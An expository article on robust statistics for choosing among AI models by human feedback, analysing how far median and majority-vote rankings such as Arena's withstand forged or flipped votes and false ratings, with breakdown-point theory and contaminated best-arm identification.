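# Choosing among AI models by median when up to half of the human feedback may be corrupted

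## The selection problem and what the median guarantees

Developers of AI models usually have several versions to choose from, and buyers can choose among models from several developers. Both need a way to pick the best candidate or rank them all. Open-ended work such as conversation and writing often has no answer key, so the choice relies on human feedback. Many people compare or score the models' answers, and a statistical procedure turns their judgments into a ranking. If anyone can take part, the participants can include people who want a particular model to win.

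The median, the middle value of a sorted list, is a standard tool in robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly false data. As long as fewer than half of the values are corrupted, they cannot move the median arbitrarily far. This does not guarantee that a choice made by median is safe, even when hostile raters are in the minority.

### Votes, ratings and scores

The best-known crowd of this kind votes on Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and picks a winner, calls a tie, or selects "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the visitor has chosen. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, and that the company's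 paid evaluation service for AI laboratories and other businesses had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue.

Developers can also use the site to choose among versions before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, allows a developer to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena privately reports a variant's result once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena tells visitors in its *FAQ* that their feedback can influence which of these models move forward.

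A rater is a person or account that supplies votes or ratings. A vote is one rater's recorded judgment of which of two models' answers is better, and a rating is a number that a rater gives to a single answer or model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses votes rather than ratings because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading standard.

Later evidence supports that choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose over time among votes from the same voter. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. "Both are bad" is an absolute verdict, much like a low rating.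 So even if every rater is honest, a comparison of ratings can be wrong when one candidate was rated a year after the other.

Votes have a drawback of their own: each one concerns only two models. To get a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a score. It makes the win probability (*p*), the probability that an honest vote favours the better of two models, a logistic function of the score difference:

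*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* is the better candidate's score and *b* is the other's. If *a* is 0.4 above *b*, then *p* is about 60%. If a third candidate scores another 0.4 lower, the formula gives the top candidate a 69% chance of beating it, even if no rater has compared those two. Arena's software uses every vote, including the false ones, to calculate the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. It reweights the votes so that pairs the site shows often do not dominate.

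Leading candidates can be very close. In the week to 6 September 2026, the top two text models scored 1507 ± 5 (27,189 votes) and 1505 ± 4 (72,099 votes), according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Arena's rankings. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a two-point lead means a win probability of about 50.3%. Even a statistically clear lead can give only a slight advantage. In the worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, the top model in a 2025 data set leads the runner-up by 26 points and their confidence intervals do not overlap, yet its win probability is roughly 54%.

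The ± figures describe the scatter expected from a limited number of honest votes and make no allowance for dishonest ones. The site's founders saw this problem early, and Chiang and colleagues described a first test for anomalous users, which compares the votes from one internet address with past votes on the same pairs of models. The median offers a different kind of protection, because it tolerates false data that get past detection.

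### Nine ratings, some of them false

Ratings are easier to start with because they are numbers and so have a median. Suppose nine raters score a candidate on a scale with no upper or lower limit, and their honest ratings are 58, 61, 63, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 81. The mean is 68, and so is the median, the fifth value in order.

Now a hostile rater replaces the person who gave 58 and enters 8,446. The mean becomes exactly 1,000, and the attacker could have made it any other value by choosing a different entry. The median moves from 68 to 70, and it would still be 70 if the entry had been a billion.

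Four hostile raters can move the median further. If they replace the four lowest ratings with enormous ones, the median rises to 81, the highest honest rating. If they replace the four highest with hugely negative ones, it falls to 58, the lowest. They can't push it outside that range because five of the nine ratings are still honest, and the fifth value in order cannot lie above all five or below all five. With five enormous false ratings, the median is one of the false values, so the attackers can set it where they like.

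The breakdown point puts a number on this difference. It is the smallest corrupted fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983, and Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate it. Take a data set *x* of *n* values and an estimate *T*, and let *y* be any data set that differs from *x* in at most *k* values. Then

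breakdown point = (1/*n*) × the smallest *k* for which |*T*(*y*) − *T*(*x*)| has no upper limit.

For the mean, *k* = 1 is enough, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*, or 1/9 in the example. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's breakdown point as ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, which is 5/9 for nine ratings. This exceeds one half only because nine is odd, and the excess vanishes as *n* grows.

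Some sources, including the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) and Loh's lecture slides *Robust statistics* (2023), report the largest fraction of corrupted data that an estimate tolerates instead of the smallest that ruins it. Under this convention, the same nine ratings give 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median. A reader comparing figures from two papers should therefore check which convention each one uses.

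The breakdown point is older than its finite-sample formula. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in a 1968 doctoral thesis and a 1971 paper, partly under the influence of Joseph Hodges, who had written in 1967 about an estimate's tolerance of extreme values. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled that the thesis had used a straight-line approximation to work out how an estimate responds to very small amounts of contamination, and that some indication was needed of how far to trust the approximation. Hampel used the distance to the nearest point at which the estimate goes to infinity.

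By Hampel's rule of thumb, the approximation is very accurate for contamination up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The median's breakdown point is one half, so these limits are about 12% and a little over 25%. Hampel, who originated the concept of the breakdown point, thus treated one half as an outer limit and expected good approximations only well below it.

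### Contaminated sources and replaced data

Donoho and Huber's definition starts from a data set that already exists. An attacker may look at all nine ratings, pick the most useful ones to replace, and choose the replacements to suit. Huber had described corruption differently in 1964, with measurement errors in mind. In what statisticians now call Huber contamination, each observation comes independently from the mixture

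(1 − ε)*F* + ε*G*

where *F* is the distribution of honest observations, *G* is any distribution whatever, and the contamination fraction ε is the share of the data that is corrupted. Each rating is honest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from *G*. The attacker controls *G*, but doesn't get to see the honest ratings and strike out the inconvenient ones.

In this model ε is a probability, so the number of false ratings varies from sample to sample. If ε = 0.4, the expected number of false ratings among nine is 3.6, but there is about a 27% chance that five or more are false, which makes them a majority and leaves the median with no protection. With 900 ratings, the chance that half or more are false is below one in a million. A statement that "40% of raters are hostile" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether 40% is the exact share in the data or the rate at which hostile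 raters turn up, since the two can differ greatly in small samples.

Huber's model leaves out many of the ways raters can corrupt feedback. For example, ten accounts controlled by one person do not behave independently, and people who watch a leaderboard can time their votes. Hampel called the model too narrow in theory, but said that it captures the most important departures from ideal data and that procedures that do well under it tend to do well more generally. He was considering gross measurement errors, which are not coordinated, so his judgment is less reassuring about hostile raters, who can work together.

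### Why no estimate of location gets past one half

No translation-equivariant estimate, however sophisticated, can withstand adversarial corruption of more than half the data. An estimate is translation-equivariant if adding the same amount to every value in the data raises the estimate by that amount. This broad class includes the mean and the median, and the property is a natural one to require when estimating a typical rating.

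*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* proves by contradiction that no translation-equivariant estimate can withstand the replacement of half the data. Suppose one could. Then there is a number *M* such that the estimate stays between −*M* and *M* whichever half an attacker replaces. If the whole original data set is shifted up by 3*M*, then by equivariance the estimate for the shifted data stays between 2*M* and 4*M*, again whichever half is replaced. Now consider a data set in which half the values are original and the other half are shifted. It is the original data with half replaced, so the estimate is at most *M*. But it is also the shifted data with half replaced, so the estimate is at least 2*M*, which is a contradiction.

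Half the raters report ratings around 68, and the other half report the same ratings plus 1,000. No one can tell from the ratings alone which half is honest.

The ceiling depends on its assumptions. Xuming He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, pointed out that cutting off an estimate at −*n* and *n* keeps it finite, so it formally never breaks down. This satisfies the definition but defeats its purpose, and requiring equivariance rules it out.

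Davies and Gather give an example with six values, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the same three shifted by a huge amount. Every translation-equivariant estimate fails on it. If one of the shifted values is changed by 0.01, the two halves are no longer exact copies, and it is easy to devise an equivariant estimate that does not fail on that particular data set, though the median still does. They add that it may be possible to find a small set of points close to a straight line even when 99% of the data are noise.

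So one half is the limit on how much worst-case corruption an estimate can withstand using only the ratings. Accidental errors will seldom produce an exact shifted copy of the honest data, but hostile raters who know roughly what honest ratings look like can come much closer. This makes the worst case more relevant here than in a laboratory. The proof assumes no outside information about who is honest, so the limit may not apply when such information is available.

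### What "bounded" leaves open

If attackers replace fewer than half of the ratings, the median is guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest ratings in the original honest data. In the example with four false ratings, that range is 58 to 81. The median may fall at either end, so how far corruption can move it depends on how widely the honest ratings are spread. The breakdown point doesn't measure that spread, which is why Loh calls it "a very rough notion". Xuming He views the concept more favorably, but thinks there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point and would weigh it against other qualities of an estimate.

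The guarantee means almost nothing on a bounded scale. If ratings run from 1 to 10, the mean stays within that range however many raters lie, so it never breaks down by the formal definition. A candidate's share of votes is also bounded, between 0% and 100%, so votes need a different definition of failure.

More seriously, the guarantee doesn't protect the order of the candidates, because two medians can both stay bounded and still change places. Suppose nine other people rate a second candidate, and their honest ratings are 53, 56, 58, 61, 63, 65, 66, 69 and 76. Each is five points below its counterpart for the first candidate, so the honest medians are 68 and 63. If two hostile raters in the first group replace the ratings of 74 and 81 with zeros, the first median drops to 63. If two in the second group replace 53 and 56 with very high numbers, the second median rises to 66, and the worse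 candidate wins. Only four of the eighteen ratings are false, about 22%, and each median is still a score that an honest rater gave to that candidate.

With one false rating in each group, the medians would have been 66 and 65, and the better candidate would have stayed ahead. The outcome depended on the size of the honest gap relative to how far the attackers could shift the medians, not on the breakdown point of one half. Someone choosing between candidates as close as Arena's top two therefore needs to know how much corruption the comparison can tolerate, given the better candidate's true lead, before the other one wins.

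## How much corruption a vote between two models withstands

A short formula gives this tolerance for a vote between two models. Each vote for model A counts as 1 and each vote for model B as 0, with ties left out. If five of nine votes favour A, the sorted list is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the median is the fifth value, 1. The median is 1 whenever A has more votes and 0 whenever B has more, so it gives the majority winner.

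The mean of the same list is A's share of the vote, here 5/9. With votes, unlike ratings, the mean and the median always lead to the same choice, because A's share exceeds one half exactly when the median is 1. Taking the median therefore protects against corruption no better than counting the votes.

### Forged votes and flipped votes

Suppose A is the better model and attackers want B to win. They can forge votes, adding false ones without seeing any honest votes these replace. They can do this by opening new accounts. They can also flip votes, seeing honest ones and changing them to their opposite, but this requires something like access to the vote database.

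If a fraction ε of all votes are forged and every forgery favours B, A's expected share is (1 − ε)*p*. A keeps its majority only if

(1 − ε)*p* > 1/2, or equivalently ε < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

This is Huber contamination with a *G* that always produces a vote for B. If the attackers instead flip a fraction ε of the votes from A to B, A's share falls to *p* − ε, and A stays ahead only if ε is below the margin δ = *p* − 1/2.

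| Win probability *p* | Lead in Elo points | Limit for forged votes | Limit for flipped votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.503 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.55 | 35 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 70 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 191 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 382 | 44.4% | 40% |
| 1.00 | infinite | 50% | 50% |

The Elo lead is 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The row for 0.60 is easy to check in counts. Say 5,000 honest voters prefer A by 3,000 to 2,000. One thousand forged votes for B bring the count to 3,000 each, and 1,000 out of 6,000 is 16.7%. Flipping 500 votes brings it to 2,500 each, and 500 out of 5,000 is 10%. One more false vote of either kind makes B the winner. A flip does the work of two forgeries because it takes a vote from A as well as giving one to B. (Measured against the honest votes alone, the forgeries come to 20%, or 2δ, which is how some published guarantees count them.)

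Only the last row reaches one half. In the example, the 2,000 honest votes for B cancel 2,000 of A's, so the attackers have to overcome only A's surplus of 1,000. Honest disagreement therefore reduces the corruption a vote can withstand. A majority vote withstands corruption up to one half only when honest voters are unanimous, and people comparing two good chatbots are far from unanimous.

The first row corresponds to the two-point gap between Arena's leading text models in September 2026. In 10,000 honest votes between models that close, the expected result is about 5,030 to 4,970. Adding 60 forged votes for the weaker model, or flipping 30 votes to it, would produce a tie, and chance typically shifts such a lead by about 100 votes. Withstanding 10% forged votes requires a lead of about 39 Elo points, and withstanding 40% requires about 280 points, which corresponds to an honest preference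 of five to one. Pooling several votes from each rater can raise *p*, but the corrupted fraction is then a fraction of raters instead of votes.

The limits apply to the honest win probability *p*, which nobody observes directly. It can't be read straight off a leaderboard, because the recorded votes may already include false ones. For example, a recorded result of 3,000 to 2,000 for A could be an honest tie at 2,000 each plus 1,000 forged votes for A.

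### Other attacks, and the number of votes

The limit for forged votes can also be written as δ/*p*. This is nearly twice the limit for flips in a close race and equal to it at *p* = 1. For a fixed total number of votes, each forgery replaces an honest vote that would have favoured A with probability *p*. At *p* = 1 every forgery replaces a vote for A, so an attacker who forges votes without seeing the honest ones does as much damage as one who flips votes for A.

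Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, compared types of corruption for the general problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Flipping votes corresponds to what they call total variation contamination, in which the attacker can shift the probability of any event by up to ε. They proved that this is at least as damaging as Huber contamination at the same ε. It is no more damaging than Huber contamination at 2ε, up to a constant factor in the number of observations required. The limits for votes are consistent with both bounds. They also studied attackers who can only remove observations. In the example, such an attacker would have to delete 1,000 of A's votes to tie the models at 2,000 each.

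They also show that, for the same type of contamination, an adaptive attacker, who sees the whole data set before corrupting it, has almost no advantage over an oblivious attacker, who fixes the corruption beforehand. So flipping votes is more powerful because it removes honest votes for A, not because the attacker knows the full count. This result applies to one decision on one data set, and doesn't cover attackers who watch a leaderboard for months and respond to it.

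These limits assume an unlimited supply of votes, and the number needed grows very quickly as corruption approaches a limit. With *p* = 0.60 and no corruption, about 130 votes give the better model a 99% chance of winning. With 10% forged votes it takes about 840, and with 16% about 85,000. At 17%, past the limit, collecting more votes makes the wrong result more likely. Vallinayagam and colleagues found more generally that a tiny increase in ε can greatly raise the number of observations required, and that a test designed for slightly too little contamination can fail completely. An analyst who puts corruption at 16% when it is really 17% may therefore pick the wrong model.

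### The mirror argument

No rule can beat these limits if votes are the only evidence. If honest voters prefer A by 3,000 to 2,000 and attackers forge 1,000 votes for B, each model ends with 3,000 votes. The record is identical if honest voters prefer B by 3,000 to 2,000 and attackers forge 1,000 votes for A. Because the right answer differs between the two cases, any rule that gets one right gets the other wrong, and a coin toss is wrong half the time in both.

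*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses a general form of this condition. Huber contamination can make two honest distributions indistinguishable if the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is at most ε/(1 − ε). The distance between a crowd that prefers A with probability *p* and one that prefers B with the same probability is 2δ. Setting 2δ equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives ε = 1 − 1/(2*p*), the limit for majority vote. The same reasoning gives a limit of δ for flips, so no rule can withstand more corruption than majority vote on this evidence.

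No rule can withstand corruption of half the votes, even if a website stores the prompt, the time and the voter's history with each one. Such records would make attackers who vote for B every time stand out, but attackers can instead imitate an honest population with the opposite preference. If 5,000 honest voters split 3,000 to 2,000 for A, 5,000 attackers can split 3,000 to 2,000 for B, with matching prompts, times and histories. Exchanging the names A and B then leaves the full record unchanged, so nothing in it favours one model over the other. The same attack works when honest voters are unanimous.

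The proof for ratings used the same idea, with a shifted copy of the honest data instead of a swapped one. In practice, bare votes are trivial to imitate. Detailed records are harder, because the attackers have to know how honest people who preferred B would behave. The argument fails if the analyst has evidence that the attackers can't copy, such as votes from people already known to be honest.

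### Why the classical definition does not fit

Because a vote share is bounded and a winner can only be A or B, neither ever breaks down in Donoho and Huber's sense.

Converting the vote share to Elo points makes the scale unbounded, but it gives an absurd breakdown point. The estimated lead becomes infinite only when one model has every vote. If A leads B by 3,000 votes to 2,000, this requires at least 2,000 flips, changing all of B's votes to A. The formal breakdown point would then be 40%, even though those flips make the correct winner's lead infinite, while the 501 flips that make the wrong model win would not count as breakdown.

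In their 2005 paper, Davies and Gather traced the difficulty to symmetry. Their theory starts from a group, a set of transformations of the data that can be combined and reversed. An equivariant estimate changes in step with each of these transformations, as the median does with shifts. Their theorem needs at least one transformation which, applied over and over, carries every possible value of the estimate arbitrarily far away. If there is one, no equivariant estimate has a breakdown point above

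(1 − Δ)/2,

where Δ is the largest share of the data that such a transformation can leave in place. A shift moves every rating, so Δ is zero and the bound is one half.

For other estimates, Δ can be large. In a later paper, Davies and Gather gave a sample of eleven values, five of them equal to 1.3, for which no equivariant measure of spread can have a breakdown point above 3/11. The median absolute deviation, a standard robust measure of spread, breaks down on this sample when a single value changes. So even in the classical theory a breakdown point can depend on the data, much as the limits for votes depend on *p*.

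For votes, the natural transformation is swapping the names of the two models, which turns a share *s* into 1 − *s*. Swapping twice restores the original data, so repeated swaps never move it far and the theorem gives no bound. Davies and Gather noted that Ruckstuhl and Welsh (2001) had already proved, in *Robust fitting of the binomial model*, that estimates with this symmetry can attain a breakdown point of 1. One way is to report 50% whatever the votes, which respects the swap and can't be moved by an attacker, but is useless. Ruckstuhl and Welsh also reached the more practical conclusion that for single yes-or-no observations, the maximum likelihood estimate, which here is the plain vote share, cannot be improved on.

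### The dispute over what breakdown means

Statisticians who commented on the 2005 paper disagreed about whether breakdown makes sense without a suitable group of transformations. Hampel replied that the original definition never required equivariance, since it was also meant to cover correlation coefficients. He wanted the breakdown point to be a flexible tool that statisticians adapt to each problem. Peter Rousseeuw (2005) agreed with Davies and Gather that useful bounds depend on equivariance. He also suggested that an estimate with several possible values breaks down as soon as any one of them does. Under that convention, a vote fails when it is tied, which takes 1,000 forgeries rather than 1,001.

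The usual reason given for the limit of one half is that nobody can tell good data from bad once most of it is bad. David Tyler (2005) accepted that this reason seems meaningful only with an appropriate group, but pointed out that the theorem leaves out every problem with a bounded range of answers, such as estimating a direction. He suggested that breakdown in those problems means a well-defined answer becoming undefined. Xuming He preferred to follow "the spirit, not the letter" of any definition, and proposed that a classification rule breaks down when it is no better than a random guess. Something very close to this happens to a vote when the mirror argument applies.

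The amount of corruption a vote withstands depends on how breakdown is defined. Hannu Oja (2005) considered a definition under which an estimate breaks down once the set of results an attacker can produce no longer depends on the honest data. Under this definition, majority vote breaks down at one half whatever the value of *p*, because an attacker with less than half the votes can't overturn a unanimous crowd. One half is therefore the figure for the most favourable crowd possible. Someone comparing two particular models needs the figure for their own crowd, which may be 5% or less.

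Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, still argued that breakdown should mean a ruinous collapse. They moved 14 of 20 data points one at a time, which raised a rank correlation from −0.332 to 1. Each value was reasonable for its sample, so they saw no breakdown. When 20 values lie near zero, moving nine of them about 200 units to the right barely changes their median, but moving a tenth makes it jump to about 100. Each flipped vote changes the share by a small, reasonable amount, as with the correlation, but the winner stays the same until one flip changes it, as with the median.

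The rejoinder also includes a method for bounded problems. The analyst chooses a forbidden value and redefines distance so that approaching this value counts as going to infinity. If the forbidden value is a 50% share, a vote breaks down under flipping when ε reaches δ. This gives the right limit, but only because the analyst has already decided that a tie is the outcome to avoid.

### Swapping the names of two models

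A year later, Davies and Gather (2006) took up Tyler's suggestion in *Addendum to the Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*. They defined a breakdown point as the smallest contamination that can produce data for which the estimate is undefined. Suppose some transformation leaves the data unchanged but must change the estimate. An equivariant estimate would then have to equal its own transformed value, which they took to be impossible, so it is undefined for those data. If the group contains a finite subgroup of *k* transformations, averaging the *k* transformed copies of any distribution produces such data. The original distribution is at most (*k* − 1)/*k* away from this average, so the breakdown point cannot exceed that value. For directions, *k* is 2 and the bound is one half.

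Leaving the two models' names alone and swapping them form a group of order 2. The addendum's bound of one half applies to votes if the procedure must name A or B, because the swap always changes the answer and an evenly split vote then has no valid winner. If the procedure reports A's share instead, the proof fails because 50% is a valid share that stays the same after the swap, which Davies and Gather took to be impossible. The proof also fails if the procedure may declare a tie, since swapping the names leaves a tie unchanged. Choosing a model to release means naming one, so in that case the bound of one half follows from the symmetry.

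It is still only an upper bound. The preprint of the addendum contains a finer bound, which the journal version left out. This bound is (*k* − 1)/*k* times the distance between the original distribution and the average of its other transformed copies. Votes have just one other copy, the crowd with its preference reversed, at a distance of 2δ. The finer bound is therefore δ, which is exactly the limit for flipped votes and reaches one half only when *p* is 1. Davies and Gather described the same pattern for directions, where the breakdown point can be close to one half if the data cluster tightly and must be low if they are widely scattered.

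When there is no natural definition of collapse, Davies and Gather suggested comparing estimates by how far corruption can move them. A breakdown function gives the smallest corrupted fraction that can move a result by at least a chosen distance. If corruption flips votes, that fraction equals the distance the vote share moves, as long as enough votes remain to flip. For example, moving the share by ten percentage points takes 10% of the votes. The better model loses its majority when the distance reaches its margin above 50%.

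## Choosing by median rating and the gap it requires

The amount of corruption a majority vote can withstand depends only on the win probability. With numerical ratings, it also depends on how the honest ratings are spread. False ratings barely move the median when many honest ratings are close to it, but they move it much further when few are.

In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) worked out the size of this effect for a general problem of choice. They call each candidate an *arm*, an option that the chooser can sample repeatedly, like the lever of a slot machine. Here each sample is one rating, which is false with probability ε. The aim is to find the arm with the highest honest median from as few samples as possible. Their example is a survey of academic salaries in which some respondents convert currencies wrongly or give yearly pay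 instead of monthly.

### How far false ratings can push a median

Suppose a model has 1,000 ratings, of which 100 are false and extremely high. The 900 honest ratings all rank below these, so the median of the full list is about the 500th lowest honest rating. The attackers have moved the median from the 50th percentile of the honest ratings to about the 56th.

In general, false ratings can push the median up to the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the honest ratings and no further. (The *q* quantile is the value with a share *q* of the ratings at or below it.) This is the first lemma in the paper, and the proof is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of honest ratings at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) the share of false ones. The share of all ratings at or below *x* is then

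(1 − ε)*F*(*x*) + ε*G*(*x*).

If every false rating lies above *x*, then *G*(*x*) is zero, and the total reaches one half only where *F*(*x*) = 1/(2(1 − ε)). Attackers can push the median up to this *x* but no further, because *G*(*x*) is never negative, so at least half of all ratings are at or below *x* whatever the false ones are. By the same argument, they can push the median down only to the 1 − 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the honest ratings. As ε approaches one half, the upper limit approaches the top of the honest ratings, which is consistent with the median's breakdown point.

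The distance from the honest median to the further of these two limits is the unavoidable bias, *U*. More ratings do not reduce it, and a different estimate may not either. Suppose that 10% of the ratings are false and the recorded ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The honest ones may run evenly from 0 to 90, with all the false ones above 90. Or they may run from 10 to 100, with all the false ones below 10. The honest median is 45 in one case and 55 in the other, but the record is the same. The recorded median, 50, is wrong by 5 either way, and no other estimate can guarantee a smaller error. (Altschuler and colleagues give the same example with different numbers.)

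### What the attacker can see and choose

So far, chance has decided which honest ratings the false ones replace. The paper distinguishes three attackers:

- An oblivious attacker fixes in advance how the false ratings will be distributed.
- A prescient attacker knows every honest rating, past and future, and knows which ones the false ratings will replace. The attacker can choose the false values to suit, but chance still decides which ratings disappear.
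- A malicious attacker has the same knowledge and can also make the replacement depend on the honest value, for example by targeting low ratings, as long as the overall rate stays at ε.

A prescient attacker can do no more damage to a median than an oblivious one, because the most damaging plan is to put every false rating at one extreme, and both can do that. *U* is therefore the same for both.

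A malicious attacker can move the median to the 1/2 + ε quantile of the honest ratings. With 1,000 ratings, this attacker replaces 100 from the lower half with very high ones. No rating above the median disappears, so the median moves up 100 places, to the 60th percentile of the honest ratings. An oblivious attacker replaces ratings picked by chance. About half of those were already above the median, and replacing them with high ratings doesn't move it, so this attacker shifts the median only about half as far when ε is small. The attackers who replaced ratings of 74 and 81 with zeros in the nine-rater example were malicious in this sense.

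### The gap between two candidates

Suppose model A has the higher honest median and attackers want B to win. They can lower A's median by its bias, *U*<sub>A</sub>, and raise B's by *U*<sub>B</sub>. If A leads by less than *U*<sub>A</sub> + *U*<sub>B</sub>, they can reverse the order, and this remains true with a million ratings of each model. For normally distributed ratings with the same spread, the figures in standard deviations are:

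| False ratings (ε) | Bias, oblivious or prescient | Bias, malicious | Gap needed, oblivious or prescient | Gap needed, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.93 | 2.56 |

If honest ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and 10% of all ratings are false, A must lead by more than 2.8 points against an oblivious attacker and 5.1 against a malicious one. If 40% are false, the required lead rises to about 19 and 26 points respectively, even though 40% is still 10 percentage points below the median's breakdown point.

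As with votes, no other method would reduce the gap needed against an oblivious attacker. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and medians *g* apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(*g*/2) − 1, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Huber contamination can hide a distance of at most ε/(1 − ε). The distance reaches this limit when Φ(*g*/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), which means *g*/2 = *U*. Up to a gap of 2*U*, attackers can therefore give both models the same distribution of recorded ratings, and knowing that the honest ratings are normal and how widely they are spread does not help.

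A limited number of ratings adds sampling error to the bias. With 10% false ratings from an oblivious or prescient attacker, the paper's bound guarantees at 99% confidence that a recorded median is within 0.41 standard deviations of the honest one after 1,000 ratings. This figure falls to 0.22 after 10,000 ratings and 0.17 after 100,000, but never below 0.14.

A smaller gap is enough if the attackers can reach only one model's ratings, since only that model's median can then be biased. Altschuler and colleagues add that the order of the medians survives if every model receives the same false ratings, as might happen with careless raters who score everything alike. This holds when the models' honest ratings differ only by a shift, but not in general. Suppose A's honest ratings are normally distributed with a median of 68 and a standard deviation of 5, while B's are normally distributed with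 a median of 66 and a standard deviation of 15. If 20% of each model's ratings are false and set to the same very high value, the recorded medians are about 69.6 for A and 70.8 for B, so the median rule chooses B even though A's honest median is higher.

### Uniform sampling and successive elimination

Subtracting both biases from the honest gap leaves the effective gap, the part of A's lead that the attackers can't hide:

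effective gap = (*m*<sub>A</sub> − *U*<sub>A</sub>) − (*m*<sub>B</sub> + *U*<sub>B</sub>),

where *m* is the honest median. If it is positive for every rival, enough ratings will identify the best model.

In uniform sampling, the simplest procedure, the analyst collects the same number of ratings for each of *k* candidates and picks the one with the highest median. To keep the winner's effective gap within a tolerance *t*, with error probability η, the analyst needs a number of ratings per candidate proportional to (1/*t*²) log(*k*/η). The winner's honest median can still trail the best one by *t* plus both candidates' biases. With a standard deviation of 10, 10% false ratings from an oblivious attacker and a tolerance of 1 point, the chosen model could be 3.8 points worse than the best.

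Uniform sampling also spends as many ratings on hopeless candidates as on close ones. Successive elimination, which Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues devised for honest data, avoids this. Altschuler and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Collect an initial batch of ratings for every candidate, because the guarantee for a contaminated median holds only above a minimum sample size.
2. Compute each remaining candidate's median, and an allowance *c* for chance that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of ratings.
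3. Drop every candidate whose median is more than 2*c* below the highest.
4. Collect more ratings for the remaining candidates and repeat from step 2 until only one is left.

The best model survives every round, with high probability, because its recorded median is at least *m*<sub>A</sub> − *U*<sub>A</sub> − *c* and a rival's is at most *m*<sub>B</sub> + *U*<sub>B</sub> + *c*. The rival's recorded lead is therefore at most 2*c* minus the effective gap, which is less than the 2*c* needed to drop A. By the same arithmetic, the rival goes out once *c* is below a quarter of the effective gap. Apart from the initial batches, the total number of ratings is at most of the order of

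the sum over all rivals *i* of (1/*g*<sub>*i*</sub>²) × log(*k*/(η*g*<sub>*i*</sub>)),

where *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the effective gap between the best model and rival *i*.

The number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of the effective gap, so even corruption well below the limit can raise it substantially. For example, with a standard deviation of 10 and an honest lead of 6 points, 10% false ratings from an oblivious attacker reduce the effective gap to 3.2 points. Dropping the rival then takes about 3.5 times as many ratings as with honest data, ignoring the logarithm. If the attacker is malicious, the effective gap falls to 0.93 points, and it takes about 41 times as many.

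For ε below 1/15, or about 6.7%, Altschuler and colleagues proved that some problems require at least on the order of the sum of (1/*g*<sub>*i*</sub>²) log(1/η) ratings, so no procedure can do much better on those problems. Their proof starts from a problem with honest data that is known to need this many. The same data could have come from a contaminated problem in which the best model's honest median is higher by *U* and each rival's is lower by *U*, with attackers hiding the extra lead. A procedure that solves the contaminated problem must also solve the honest one, so it needs at least as many ratings.

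The two bounds still differ by a logarithmic factor, which the 2018 paper left as an open question. In *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026) settled the corresponding question for uncontaminated, normally distributed data, up to constant factors. They proved that the number of samples needed depends on the gaps and on how widely the sampling effort is spread across gaps of different sizes. Their theorem does not cover contaminated data.

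Successive elimination depends mainly on the effective gap being positive. If the gap is negative, the procedure can drop the best model and report the attackers' choice without warning, because the cut-off in step 3 allows for chance but not for bias. The analyst therefore has to establish beforehand that the gap is large enough. This requires upper limits on ε, on the spread of the honest ratings, and on how sparse those ratings are near the median. Altschuler and colleagues concede that the last two would be "hard or even impossible to estimate in practice".

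The paper also uses the same ratings to assess how good the winner is. It estimates their median absolute deviation (the median distance of the ratings from their own median) and uses it to find a level that a given share of the winner's honest ratings should exceed. Corruption biases this estimate too, so the level must be lower as ε rises.

### Why the leader cannot go out early

Some faster algorithms for honest data can drop the best candidate as long as they keep one almost as good. Median elimination, for example, removes the lower half of the candidates in each round and allows a small loss each time. The permitted losses shrink from round to round, so their total stays within the tolerance. This works because gaps in honest data add up. If B is 1 point behind A, and C is 1 point behind B, then C is 2 points behind A.

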